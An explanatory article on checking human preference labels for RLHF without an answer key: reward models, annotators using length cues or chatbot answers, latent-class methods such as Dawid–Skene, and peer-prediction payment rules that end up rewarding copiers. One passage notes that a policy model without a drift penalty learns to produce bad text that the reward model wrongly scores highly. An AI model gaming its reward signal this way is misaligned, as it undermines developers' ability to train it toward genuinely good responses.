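# Checking Subjective Labels Without Ground Truth: Human Preference Rankings of Language Model Responses

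## Preference labels and the missing answer key

A preference label is a person's statement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy these labels in large numbers and train their models towards the responses people favour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what a good answer is, but most people can pick the better of two. For the same reason, the labels are hard to check. A company can count them and look for gaps, but it has no list of right answers to compare them with.

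### From one comparison to a trained model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. One comparison contains two responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors, while the other is 53 words long and amounts to "it depends on the person". An annotator, someone paid to label, picks one.

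*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step training process that uses that choice. Developers first take a model that can only continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it replies like an assistant. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the main model writes many responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the main model learns to produce bad text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Direct preference optimization,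 a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, so it needs the labels just as much.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. For mathematics or code, where a program can often check the result, they also train the model on the outcome of that check. They use preference labels where no such check exists.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects labels to scores. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

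$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the long necklace answer a score of 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.449, so the probability is 1/1.449, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that 69 labels in 100 will favour the long answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction, because the probability depends only on the gap.

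Training then compares the prediction with the label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. Here, it is 0.37 if the annotator chose the long answer and 1.17 if they chose the short one. Developers adjust the reward model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. This is a binary logit model, the standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from what they choose. The calculation treats a label the same whether the annotator thought about it for five minutes or only glanced at the length of the responses.

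### What it would mean for a label to be wrong

If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, a supervisor can look at the photograph and mark the label wrong. The photograph has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the annotator reports. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that preference annotation typically has no "true label", because two annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly contrasts preference data with mathematical datasets, describing preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and from a particular cultural background.

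Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two passable poems. Unlike the question of who the president of the United States is, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer to check against. Even when a prompt does have a factual answer, a preference label doesn't show that the preferred response is correct. Both responses may be wrong, and the label records only which one the annotator found less bad.

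Disagreement of this kind is common. Four people labelled each MultiPref pair, and in about 39 percent of pairs they disagreed over which response was better, after the researchers set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, they disagreed in 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from taste and from vague prompts, and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

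That is probably right as a description of the pairs, but it is less certain as a description of the annotators, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. The necklace pair is one of their examples of a disagreement over length. Both annotators may have read both answers, with one valuing the detail and the other finding the list tiresome. But the recorded disagreement would look the same if one of them simply clicked on the longer answer every time.

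Liu and colleagues treat a careful annotator's label as a random draw from a population in which, for each pair, some share of people would prefer the first response. If 60 percent of careful people would choose the long necklace answer, then about four in ten careful annotators will choose the short one. A single label therefore can't prove that an annotator is good or bad, whether or not it matches the majority.

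The literature models the missing answer key in two ways. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) assume that each question has a true answer, which annotators try to guess and the buyer cannot see. Liu and colleagues assume no true answer and model only how the population is split. Preference labels can fit the first model if "truth" means whatever most careful readers would choose, but then a careful person with minority taste counts as having guessed badly, which seems wrong. The choice of model makes little practical difference to the buyer, who has nothing to check the labels against in either case.

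### Why the trained model cannot grade the annotator

The buyer can learn something about the quality of a whole dataset by training the model on it and seeing whether the model improves, since experiments that Liu and colleagues cite show that trained models get worse as the share of noisy labels rises. The buyer learns almost nothing about any one annotator this way.

Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by week four or five. He puts the price of one human label at one dollar to more than ten, so the contract buys roughly 50,000 to 500,000 labels. A person who labels 1,000 pairs a week contributes 6,000 of them. The buyer mixes these with other annotators' labels, and often with labels from AI systems, then trains the model and tests it on dozens of measures.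 If the scores disappoint, the cause may be the prompts, the instructions, the training settings or any of the other annotators.

In principle, the buyer could check one annotator's work by retraining the model without that person's labels and comparing the two models. This would require a separate run for every annotator, and the difference would have to exceed the ordinary variation between runs. By then the annotator has been paid and may have moved on. Liu and colleagues identify these three obstacles when they call the trained model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort.

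### The principal, the annotator and the report

Economists have a standard model for paying someone whose effort you cannot see. The principal, here the company buying labels, pays the agent, here the annotator. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the annotator values the payment but finds effort burdensome. This burden rises with care, and may rise faster as the labels approach perfection. The company wants more informative labels but would rather pay less for them. It sees the labels but not the care behind them, so an annotator can save effort without bearing the full consequences.

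These problems can arise without bad intent. Liu and colleagues start from tiredness and lack of expertise, and assume that without monitoring, annotators will drift towards whichever labels take the least effort. Rawat allows for inattentive annotators as well as strategic or ideologically motivated ones, and concludes more generally that the method of collecting feedback affects which preferences the company observes.

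In Liu and colleagues' model, annotators who aren't trying choose labels at random. This is a fairly benign kind of laziness because it adds noise, but each annotator's choices are independent of the others', so they don't push the labels in a common direction. However, annotators in a hurry usually have a better shortcut than random guessing, and the same shortcut is available to everyone else. Zhang and colleagues build this into their model of crowdsourced labelling by separating what annotators can know from what they submit.

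The *careful signal* is the judgment an annotator reaches after reading and thinking. The *cheap signal* is anything the annotator can report with little effort that other annotators can also obtain. The *report* is the label the annotator submits, which may depend on either signal or both. On the necklace pair, an annotator's careful signal might be that the short answer is more useful. A cheap signal is that the long one looks more thorough at a glance. The principal receives only the label, "long" or "short".

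If reading a pair of responses and glancing at it would lead an annotator to the same preference, the label is the same either way. If they would lead to different preferences, the principal still can't tell which one the label reflects. Annotators can also mix the two methods, reading some pairs and glancing at the rest, or using a glance to decide close calls.

### Where cheap signals come from

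An annotator can judge length, layout and confidence of tone without reading the responses closely. This is a problem because these features correlate with people's preferences, though less than one might fear, so an annotator who relies on them can look better than one flipping a coin.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Their fullest analysis covers about 127,000 votes and accounts for which models were competing and various presentation features. A lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and the same lead in length with 8 percent higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these correspond to about a 53 and 52 percent chance of winning. A measure of varied vocabulary had a larger association,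 at 17 percent, and visitors can notice vocabulary only by reading, so the votes reflect more than a glance at the answers. The researchers also warn that longer answers may win because they are more complete, in which case length is partly a sign of quality.

An annotator can beat chance in some datasets just by choosing the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a test in which a language model following that rule matched 57.1 percent of human labels from Chatbot Arena, another voting site, and 57.7 percent from PRISM, a separate collection of human comparisons. Chance would give 50 percent. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2 percent. Annotators who always chose the longer response would have produced a much wider gap. Length is a poor substitute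 for reading, but using it takes no effort, and a principal looking at a few dozen labels would struggle to tell the resulting labels from ordinary human disagreement.

Tone is harder to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, so a quick judgement can differ from a careful one.

The other source is a second language model. An annotator can paste the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and submit its answer, as some contractors have done. The price gap makes this tempting. Lambert estimates that a label from a leading model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs a dollar or more. An annotator who submits the model's answer is therefore reselling it for at least a hundred times its price to a company that could have bought it directly but wanted a human preference.

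Model verdicts are more troublesome than length because they tend to agree with one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human and model preferences on 30 pairs of responses with equivalent content, one formatted with headings and bullet points and the other written in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 63 and 50 percent of the time and agreed with each other on only 53 percent of pairs, barely above chance. Four of the five language models almost always chose the formatted version. The study was small, and careful reading would have revealed little difference between the responses in each pair. Still, the pattern fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are the reverse. If reliability is measured by agreement, annotators who all consult chatbots may well look more reliable than annotators who all read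 the responses themselves.

The principal can compute the length or layout of every response exactly, and only has to guess which features annotators look at. It cannot see what a chatbot told a particular annotator, because it knows neither which model the annotator used nor how the request was worded. At best, it can give the same pairs to a popular model and hope that the answers resemble the ones annotators received. In practice the two sources overlap, because a model that favours headings and bullet points produces much the same labels as a glance at the layout.

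Zhang and colleagues write that a principal that lacks the ground truth cannot tell the careful signal from the low-effort one "without further assumptions". Suppose the principal has only a table showing which annotator chose which response in each pair. What can it learn from the table about how the annotators made their choices, and what would it have to assume, or find out some other way, to learn more?

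## Why the labels alone cannot show what they measure

A table of labels shows precisely how often annotators agree, but not which qualities of the responses they are judging, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't change that.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Two annotators label many pairs of responses. A hidden cue points to the first response in half the pairs and to the second in the other half. Each annotator reports the cue correctly on 90 percent of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82 percent.

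Two different worlds fit this description. In one, the cue is the preference a person would reach after reading both responses carefully. In the other, the cue is which response is longer, and the annotators misjudge the length one time in ten. In either world, both annotators choose the first response on 41 percent of pairs, both choose the second on 41 percent, and they split on the other 18 percent, half in each direction. These percentages are all the table contains. More pairs would let the principal estimate them more exactly, but they are the same in both worlds. A third or a tenth annotator wouldn't help either, because the chance of any pattern of labels depends on how faithfully each person follows the cue, not on what the cue is.

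Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited sample of the data would be enough to determine it. What these labels measure is not identifiable from the labels alone. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge legal writing by language models, describes a practical version of this problem, warning that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

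The distinction between careful and cheap signals comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on crowdsourced labels, which describes the problem with a causal model. A question has a true answer $Y$. Annotator $i$ can obtain a careful signal $X_i$, which depends on $Y$, and a cheap signal $Z_i$, which may or may not depend on it. Once $Y$ is fixed, $X_i$ and $Z_i$ are independent, but two annotators' cheap signals can still be correlated with each other, for instance because both come from language models trained on similar data. Each annotator reports some function of $X_i$ and $Z_i$, possibly with randomness. The two worlds are two cases of this model, one where everyone reports $X_i$ and one where everyone reports $Z_i$. Zhang and colleagues therefore remark that the principal needs further assumptions to tell the signals apart.

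### Measuring the length doesn't settle it

One could reply that the principal can measure length. In the second world, annotators choose the longer response on 90 percent of pairs, which a company would surely notice.

If annotators choose the longer response on 90 percent of pairs, the principal can't conclude anything from this without assuming how often careful people prefer the longer response. If careful people always preferred it, careful annotators with 90 percent accuracy would also choose it on 90 percent of pairs. Nobody believes that they always do, so a weak assumption is enough here. If the principal assumes that careful people prefer the longer response at most 70 percent of the time, those same careful annotators should choose it on at most 66 percent of pairs, and a figure of 90 percent shows that the annotators are using length as a shortcut.

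Real figures are much less extreme. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response on 58 percent of pairs, about the share that the length rule matched in the Chatbot Arena and PRISM data. One explanation is that everybody reads carefully and the considered preference favours the longer response on 60 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). Another is that the considered preference is unrelated to length, but on one pair in five, perhaps the tedious ones, both annotators give up and go by length (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58). Unless the principal records something that identifies the tedious pairs, the combined table of labels and lengths is identical under both explanations, including the 82 percent agreement, even though a fifth of the labels in the second case contain no considered judgment.

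So the principal needs to know how much careful people value length, and the literature doesn't offer a settled number. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often want detail, which takes space. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, found that human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the gap in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. Estimating careful people's preference from ordinary annotation is also circular, because it assumes that those annotators were careful.

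And length is the easy case. The principal can only run this check on cues that it has thought of and can measure.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A large literature covers how to judge annotators without an answer key, and many of its methods work. They estimate how closely each annotator follows whatever the annotators have in common.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) assigns each annotator a reliability $\theta$ and assumes that the annotator is right with probability $(1+\theta)/2$. An annotator who flips a coin has reliability 0, and one who is always right has reliability 1. The paper also assumes that annotators err independently. The correlation between two annotators' labels, $C_{ij}$, is then $\theta_i\theta_j$.

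With two annotators, the principal can only learn this product. Agreement on 82 percent of pairs and disagreement on 18 percent gives a correlation of 0.64. That fits two annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but it fits one perfect annotator and one who is right 82 percent of the time (1 × 0.64) just as well. A third annotator breaks the tie, because

$$\theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}$$

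If the third annotator also agrees with each of the others 82 percent of the time, then $\theta^2$ = 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64, so $\theta$ is 0.8 and each of the three is right 90 percent of the time. But three people who are each wrong 90 percent of the time would produce the same table, so Bonald and Combes assume that the average reliability is positive.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, derive more general conditions from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. They consider items that fall into $r$ hidden classes, and assume that the observed labels are independent within each class. Two annotators are never enough to recover the classes and the error rates. With three annotators, recovery works if the numbers of options they can choose from, each capped at $r$, add up to at least $2r+2$. With two classes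 and two options each, both the sum and the threshold are 6, so three annotators just suffice. The result is generic, which means that it can fail for exceptional parameter values. For example, it fails if one annotator clicks at random, because only two useful annotators remain. The result also holds only up to "label swapping", meaning that the data separate the items into two classes but do not show which class is "first response better" and which is "second response better". Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, similarly prove that a large class of payment schemes can never pay honest annotators strictly more than annotators who all swap the labels consistently.

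In both of the worlds above, these methods correctly estimate that each annotator follows the cue 90 percent of the time. If the cue is length, the "reliability" they estimate is how often an annotator picks the longer response.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The model gives each item one hidden true answer and each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to report each answer for each possible true answer. It assumes that, given the true answer, the annotators' reports are independent of one another.

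The difficulty is that the principal could estimate the error rates if it knew the true answers, and could estimate the true answers if it knew the error rates, but it knows neither. Expectation-maximization, or EM, gets around this by alternating between them. It starts from a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator matches the guess. It then recalculates the probable truth for every item, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats until the numbers stop moving. In the simplest version, where annotator $i$ has a single accuracy $a_i$ and the two answers are equally common, the second step is a weighted vote:

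$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first is better})}{P(\text{second is better})}=\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 otherwise. An annotator with 98 percent accuracy gets a weight of 3.9, one with 75 percent gets 1.1, and one with 50 percent gets 0.

This is a sensible way to treat a crowd in which some people label carefully and others click at random, but it fails badly when some of them copy other people's labels.

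### Four copiers among ten annotators

In a hypothetical group of ten annotators, six are careful, and each matches a shared considered preference on 75 percent of pairs, so any two of them agree 62.5 percent of the time. The other four paste each pair into the same language model and submit its answer, each making a copying error on 2 percent of pairs, so any two of them agree 96 percent of the time. Under the simplifying assumption that the model's answer is independent of the considered preference, a careful annotator and a copier agree half the time.

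A majority vote among the six careful annotators, with ties broken at random, matches the preference on about 90 percent of pairs. When the four copiers are added, the majority vote of all ten matches the preference on only 69 percent of pairs and matches the language model on 81 percent. The copiers can sway the result even though they are outnumbered, because they nearly always vote the same way while the careful annotators' votes usually cancel out in part.

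EM then makes this worse. The table gives the accuracy EM assigns to each kind of annotator when it starts from the majority vote and there are enough pairs to make chance variation negligible.

| Round | Copier's estimated accuracy | Careful annotator's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 53% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

After the first round, a copier's vote has a weight of about 1.4 and a careful annotator's about 0.65. Four copiers who agree therefore outvote six careful annotators who all disagree with them, by 5.6 to 3.9. This shifts the estimated truth further towards the language model's answer, which raises the copiers' estimated accuracy and gives their votes more weight in the next round. By the third round, the copiers' estimated accuracy is nearly perfect and the careful annotators' is no better than chance. A principal that used these estimates to dismiss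 its worst annotators would dismiss all six people who read the responses.

Bonald and Combes's method reaches the same result without iterating. It estimates each annotator's reliability from the two other annotators whose labels correlate most strongly with each other. For a careful annotator, those two are copiers, whose labels are uncorrelated with the careful annotator's, so the estimate is zero.

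The fitting procedure isn't the cause of this. EM can stop at an answer that fits the data better than similar answers do but isn't the best overall. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) provides a better starting point that provably avoids this under certain conditions. One is that in each of three groups of annotators, the right label is on average more likely than any wrong one. Both hidden cues in the mixed crowd meet that condition if each group contains at least one careful annotator and one copier. The copied answer also fits the data far better than the preference does, so EM isn't stopping at a worse fit when it returns the copied answer.

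We can measure in bits how much better the language model's answer explains the labels than the considered preference does, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Four independent annotators would produce four bits per pair. The four copiers produce only about 1.6, because one copier's label nearly determines the other three, so their labels share the remaining 2.4 bits. The six careful annotators produce about 5.5 bits of a possible 6 and share about 0.5. The Dawid–Skene model explains all the agreement in the table with one hidden answer per pair. That answer accounts for 2.4 bits per pair if it is the language model's and 0.5 if it is the considered preference. The difference of about 2 bits makes each pair's labels about four times as probable if the hidden answer is the language model's, and these factors multiply across pairs. At these accuracies, it would take about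 eighteen careful annotators to share as many bits as four copiers do.

### What conditional independence buys

The assumption that failed is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's report gives no further information about another's. This assumption lets statisticians infer accuracy from agreement. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) explains how this works when the same model is applied to medical diagnostic tests. The model attributes any correlation between two tests to the condition they both detect, so under the model, two strongly associated tests must both be accurate.

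They also show what happens when this is false, using three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. Without using the known status, the model estimated that 54 percent had impaired hearing, but 42 percent did. It estimated the first test's false alarm rate at 13 percent, but the true rate was 40 percent. All three tests were positive for 207 people, and the model gave each of them a 99 percent chance of impairment, but 63 percent of them were impaired. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the model treated the shared mistakes as evidence that the tests were accurate.

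With three tests, the data can't show whether conditional independence holds, because a model that assumes it can reproduce the table. More tests allow some checks. In the mixed crowd, a suspicious principal could notice that the Bonald and Combes formula gives a careful annotator 75 percent accuracy when it uses two other careful annotators but 50 percent when it uses two copiers. The two estimates can't both be right. But Pepe and Janes argue that some untestable assumption remains however many tests there are. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), describes the estimates as having "no basis" when conditional independence fails.

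Having annotators consult different chatbots restores little or no independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families how one sentence bears on another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main dataset. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and about 2.0 on a separate task of choosing between two responses. The same measure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. Kohli could measure this correlation only because an answer key defined which answers were wrong.

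Conditional independence can also fail when annotators don't copy each other. If some careful annotators prefer detailed responses and others prefer brief ones, their labels will cluster by preference. A model that assumes a single hidden true label for each comparison may then infer labels that match the more uniform group's preferences and underestimate the reliability of the other annotators.

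### Two hidden causes, and no names for them

The natural fix is to allow for two hidden causes instead of one, and in principle it works well. Two causes with two values each make four classes of pair, and by a general result of Allman and colleagues, five annotators who choose between two options are generically enough to recover four classes. The ten annotators in the mixed crowd meet the condition for this result. A principal with enough data, and reason to believe that there are four classes, could discover that six annotators loosely follow one cue while four closely follow another.

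The labels alone still wouldn't show which cue is the considered preference. Four people might be copying a chatbot, or they might be experts with demanding shared standards, working alongside six people who half-heartedly glance at the length. Both cases would produce the same table, and many managers would find the second more plausible.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, face this problem with panels of language models that score responses. Their method separates a hidden quality factor from shared influences such as a liking for long answers, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent across 12 public benchmarks. But it needs a final step to identify which factor is quality. By default, they choose the factor behind the strongest shared variation across judges, assuming that quality affects all judges while other influences are weaker or affect only some. That may be reasonable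 for their panels, but in the mixed crowd it would choose the chatbot's answer. They offer two alternatives for when the default looks doubtful. One is to prefer a factor that is spread evenly over many judges, which assumes that many judges are careful. The other is to use a small set of items that people have rated, which adds information from outside the table. *JABER* (2026) describes a more cautious design that assigns probabilities to both explanations of agreement, correct labels and shared bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive.

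Yang and colleagues bring in outside information differently. They had a language model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, then checked whether practising lawyers could recover the intended order. The lawyers' comparisons matched it 67 percent of the time. Because the researchers know the intended order independently of the labels, they can test whether the labels track it. But the test depends on how the responses were constructed. If the better versions also tend to be longer, an annotator who judges only by length will pass it too.

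## Paying annotators for agreement, and why cheap signals win

Statistical methods can help estimate which annotators were careful, but only after the labels have arrived. Economists have tried to influence the labels beforehand by choosing a payment rule under which careful and honest work earns the most. Without an answer key, whoever is paying can only compare an annotator's reports with those of other annotators, an approach known as peer prediction. In theory it works very well, provided that each annotator has only one thing to report.

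### From matching to predicting

The simplest rule is output agreement, which pays two annotators if they submit the same label. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite the ESP game, a 2004 computer game for labelling images, as an example.

Suppose a principal has many questions like the one about necklaces, each with a long and a short answer. Careful annotators prefer the long answer 70 percent of the time. Their preferences on the same question are correlated, so an annotator who prefers the short answer should expect 40 percent of the others to prefer it too, rather than the overall 30 percent. One who prefers the long answer should expect 74 percent to agree.

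Output agreement gives an annotator who prefers the short answer a reason to lie, because reporting "short" has a 40 percent chance of matching and reporting "long" has a 60 percent chance. It also rewards annotators for not reading the answers, since they always match if they all click "long", while honest annotators match only 64 percent of the time.

In 2014, Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen analysed output agreement in terms of common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Two people looking at the same screen have common knowledge of which answer is longer. Neither knows which answer the other found more useful, so matching on usefulness is riskier.

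Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 with a payment rule that removes one reason for annotators to lie. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain the rule in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. The principal uses one annotator's report to predict what a second annotator will say, then pays the first according to the prediction's accuracy. The payment uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to whoever states the true probabilities. One such formula is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the second annotator's actual report.

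In the example, the principal predicts a 40 percent chance that the second annotator says "short" if the first reports "short", and a 26 percent chance if the first reports "long". A first annotator who prefers the short answer believes the 40 percent figure is correct. With logarithms to base 2, this annotator's expected score is −0.97 for reporting "short" and −1.04 for reporting "long", so they expect to earn more by reporting honestly, even though they expect to be in the minority. The principal can add a constant to keep the payments positive.

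But the principal has to know the 30, 40 and 74 percent in advance, and it would usually have to collect honest labels to learn them. The lazy crowd also still does better, with each annotator scoring −0.43 if everyone clicks "long", compared with an average of −0.87 if everyone is honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing the percentages in advance. The principal can ask annotators to predict one another's answers, or give each annotator many items and learn the patterns from their reports.

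### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec took the first route in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. He designed it for subjective data, where no right answer need exist, so it seems a natural fit for preference labels. Each annotator submits a label and also predicts what share of the others will choose each label. Write $x_i$ for annotator $i$'s label, $p_i(x)$ for the share that $i$ predicts for label $x$, and $f(x)$ for the share that actually report it. The principal picks another annotator $j$ at random and pays $i$

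$$\log_2\frac{p_i(x_j)}{f(x_j)}+\alpha\,\log_2\frac{f(x_i)}{p_j(x_i)}$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, the information score, rewards a label that is more common than $j$ predicted. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them and must be greater than 1.

Suppose that 40 percent of a large crowd prefer the short necklace answer. Those who prefer it predict a share of 40 percent, and the rest predict 26 percent. If $j$ prefers the long answer, reporting "short" earns an information score of 0.64, because that label is more common than $j$ predicted, while reporting "long" earns −0.31. If $j$ prefers the short answer, the prediction is exactly right, so both labels earn zero.

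The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who prefer the short answer give higher estimates of its popularity than people who prefer the long one. In an infinitely large crowd, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium has a higher average information score.

Prelec's truth serum assumes an infinite crowd, which is a serious problem for preference labelling, where a typical pair receives between one and five labels. Later versions work with small groups. Kong and Schoenebeck also point out that Prelec proved only that honesty does at least as well as other equilibria, so many of them might tie with it.

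The truth serum offers some protection against copying. If everyone submits the same chatbot's answer without error, everyone also predicts unanimity, and the information scores are zero. In a large crowd of copiers who each make an error on 2 percent of pairs, the average information score is about 0.10, compared with 0.14 in a large crowd of careful annotators who each match a shared considered preference 75 percent of the time. But this protection disappears when annotators judge the shared cue a little imprecisely. If they judge length by eye and get it wrong 10 percent of the time, their average score is 0.21, which is higher than the careful annotators' score. The truth serum rewards information that the rest of the crowd couldn't fully predict, and imprecise judgments of length provide a lot of it.

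### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

The other route is to use many items. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, start from the problem that with one item, the principal can't distinguish two annotators who looked and agreed from two who always give the same answer. With several items, it can estimate how often their labels would match anyway and subtract that. The result is the correlated agreement score:

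$$P(\text{same label on the same pair})-P(\text{same label on different pairs})$$

To pay two annotators for agreement, the principal picks a pair of responses that both labelled and awards a point if their labels match. It then takes one annotator's label on a second pair and the other's label on a third pair, and deducts a point if those labels match. The annotators see the pairs in random order, so they can't tell which will be used to award points and which to deduct them.

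Two annotators who always click "long" match every time on both shared and different pairs, so they score zero. Honest annotators in the example match on 64 percent of shared pairs and 58 percent of different ones, so they score 0.06. The annotator who prefers the short answer now has no reason to lie, because "short" matches 40 percent of the others on that question, above its background rate of 30 percent, while "long" matches 60 percent, below its background rate of 70 percent.

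Shnayder and colleagues give a short proof that no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty. In the example, two honest annotators both say "short" on 12 percent of shared pairs, 3 points more than the 9 percent expected by chance. Both saying "long" has the same excess, and the two kinds of disagreement each fall 3 points short of chance. Honest annotators therefore score 0.03 for each label, or 0.06 in total. If either annotator always gives the same label, one excess and one shortfall cancel out, and the score is zero. If only one annotator swaps the labels, both score −0.06. If both swap them, they score 0.06 again. Randomising gives an average of these outcomes. The guarantee needs only two annotators and three items.

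Many preference datasets also record how much better one response is than the other, which makes a score based on plain agreement easier to exploit. An annotator who thinks "slightly better" can expect many others to say "much better", so everyone may gain by reporting the two grades as one. Shnayder and colleagues tested for this in 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition that rules out merging grades held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with more. Their version of the score removes the incentive by counting any two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

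### What the theory guarantees when there is one signal

Kong and Schoenebeck's framework explains why these rules succeed. They propose paying each annotator the mutual information between that annotator's reports and another's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. By the data processing inequality, altering a signal without consulting anything new can't increase what it reveals about something else. Lying, merging grades and answering partly at random all alter the signal this way, so they can't increase the payment.

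Kong and Schoenebeck show that the truth serum and the correlated agreement score both fit this framework. They can improve on both methods when there are unlimited interchangeable questions. Honesty is then each annotator's best strategy whatever the others do, and the principal needs neither predictions nor prior knowledge.

They extend it to costly effort by assuming that an annotator who makes no effort receives a useless signal, independent of everyone else's. Dasgupta and Ghosh similarly assume that a lazy annotator is right half the time, by guessing. When lazy annotators click at random, as they sometimes do, the guarantees hold and payments can make careful work worthwhile.

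An annotator who asks a chatbot, however, gains a second signal. The chatbot's answer isn't derived from the careful signal, so the data processing inequality doesn't prevent it from carrying more information about another annotator's reports. The inequality only limits a report to the information in all of the annotator's signals combined, and the annotator can submit just one label. If payment rises with shared information, the annotator earns the most by submitting whichever signal other people share most closely.

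### Paying the mixed crowd

The mixed crowd of six careful annotators and four copiers shows how large the difference can be. Any two annotators would agree on 50 percent of pairs by chance, so the correlated agreement score is their actual agreement rate minus 0.5.

| | Paired with a careful annotator | Paired with a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 0.125 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0.461 |

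If the principal pairs annotators at random, a careful annotator averages 0.07 points and a copier 0.15. A careful annotator who starts copying gets 0.20, almost three times as much, without reading anything. Larger payments don't help, because raising the rate to compensate for the effort of reading also raises the reward for copying. At $8 a point, two careful annotators earn $1 each per pair, while two copiers earn $3.69 each. Paying by mutual information widens the gap, since two careful annotators share about 0.05 bits per pair and two copiers about 0.76.

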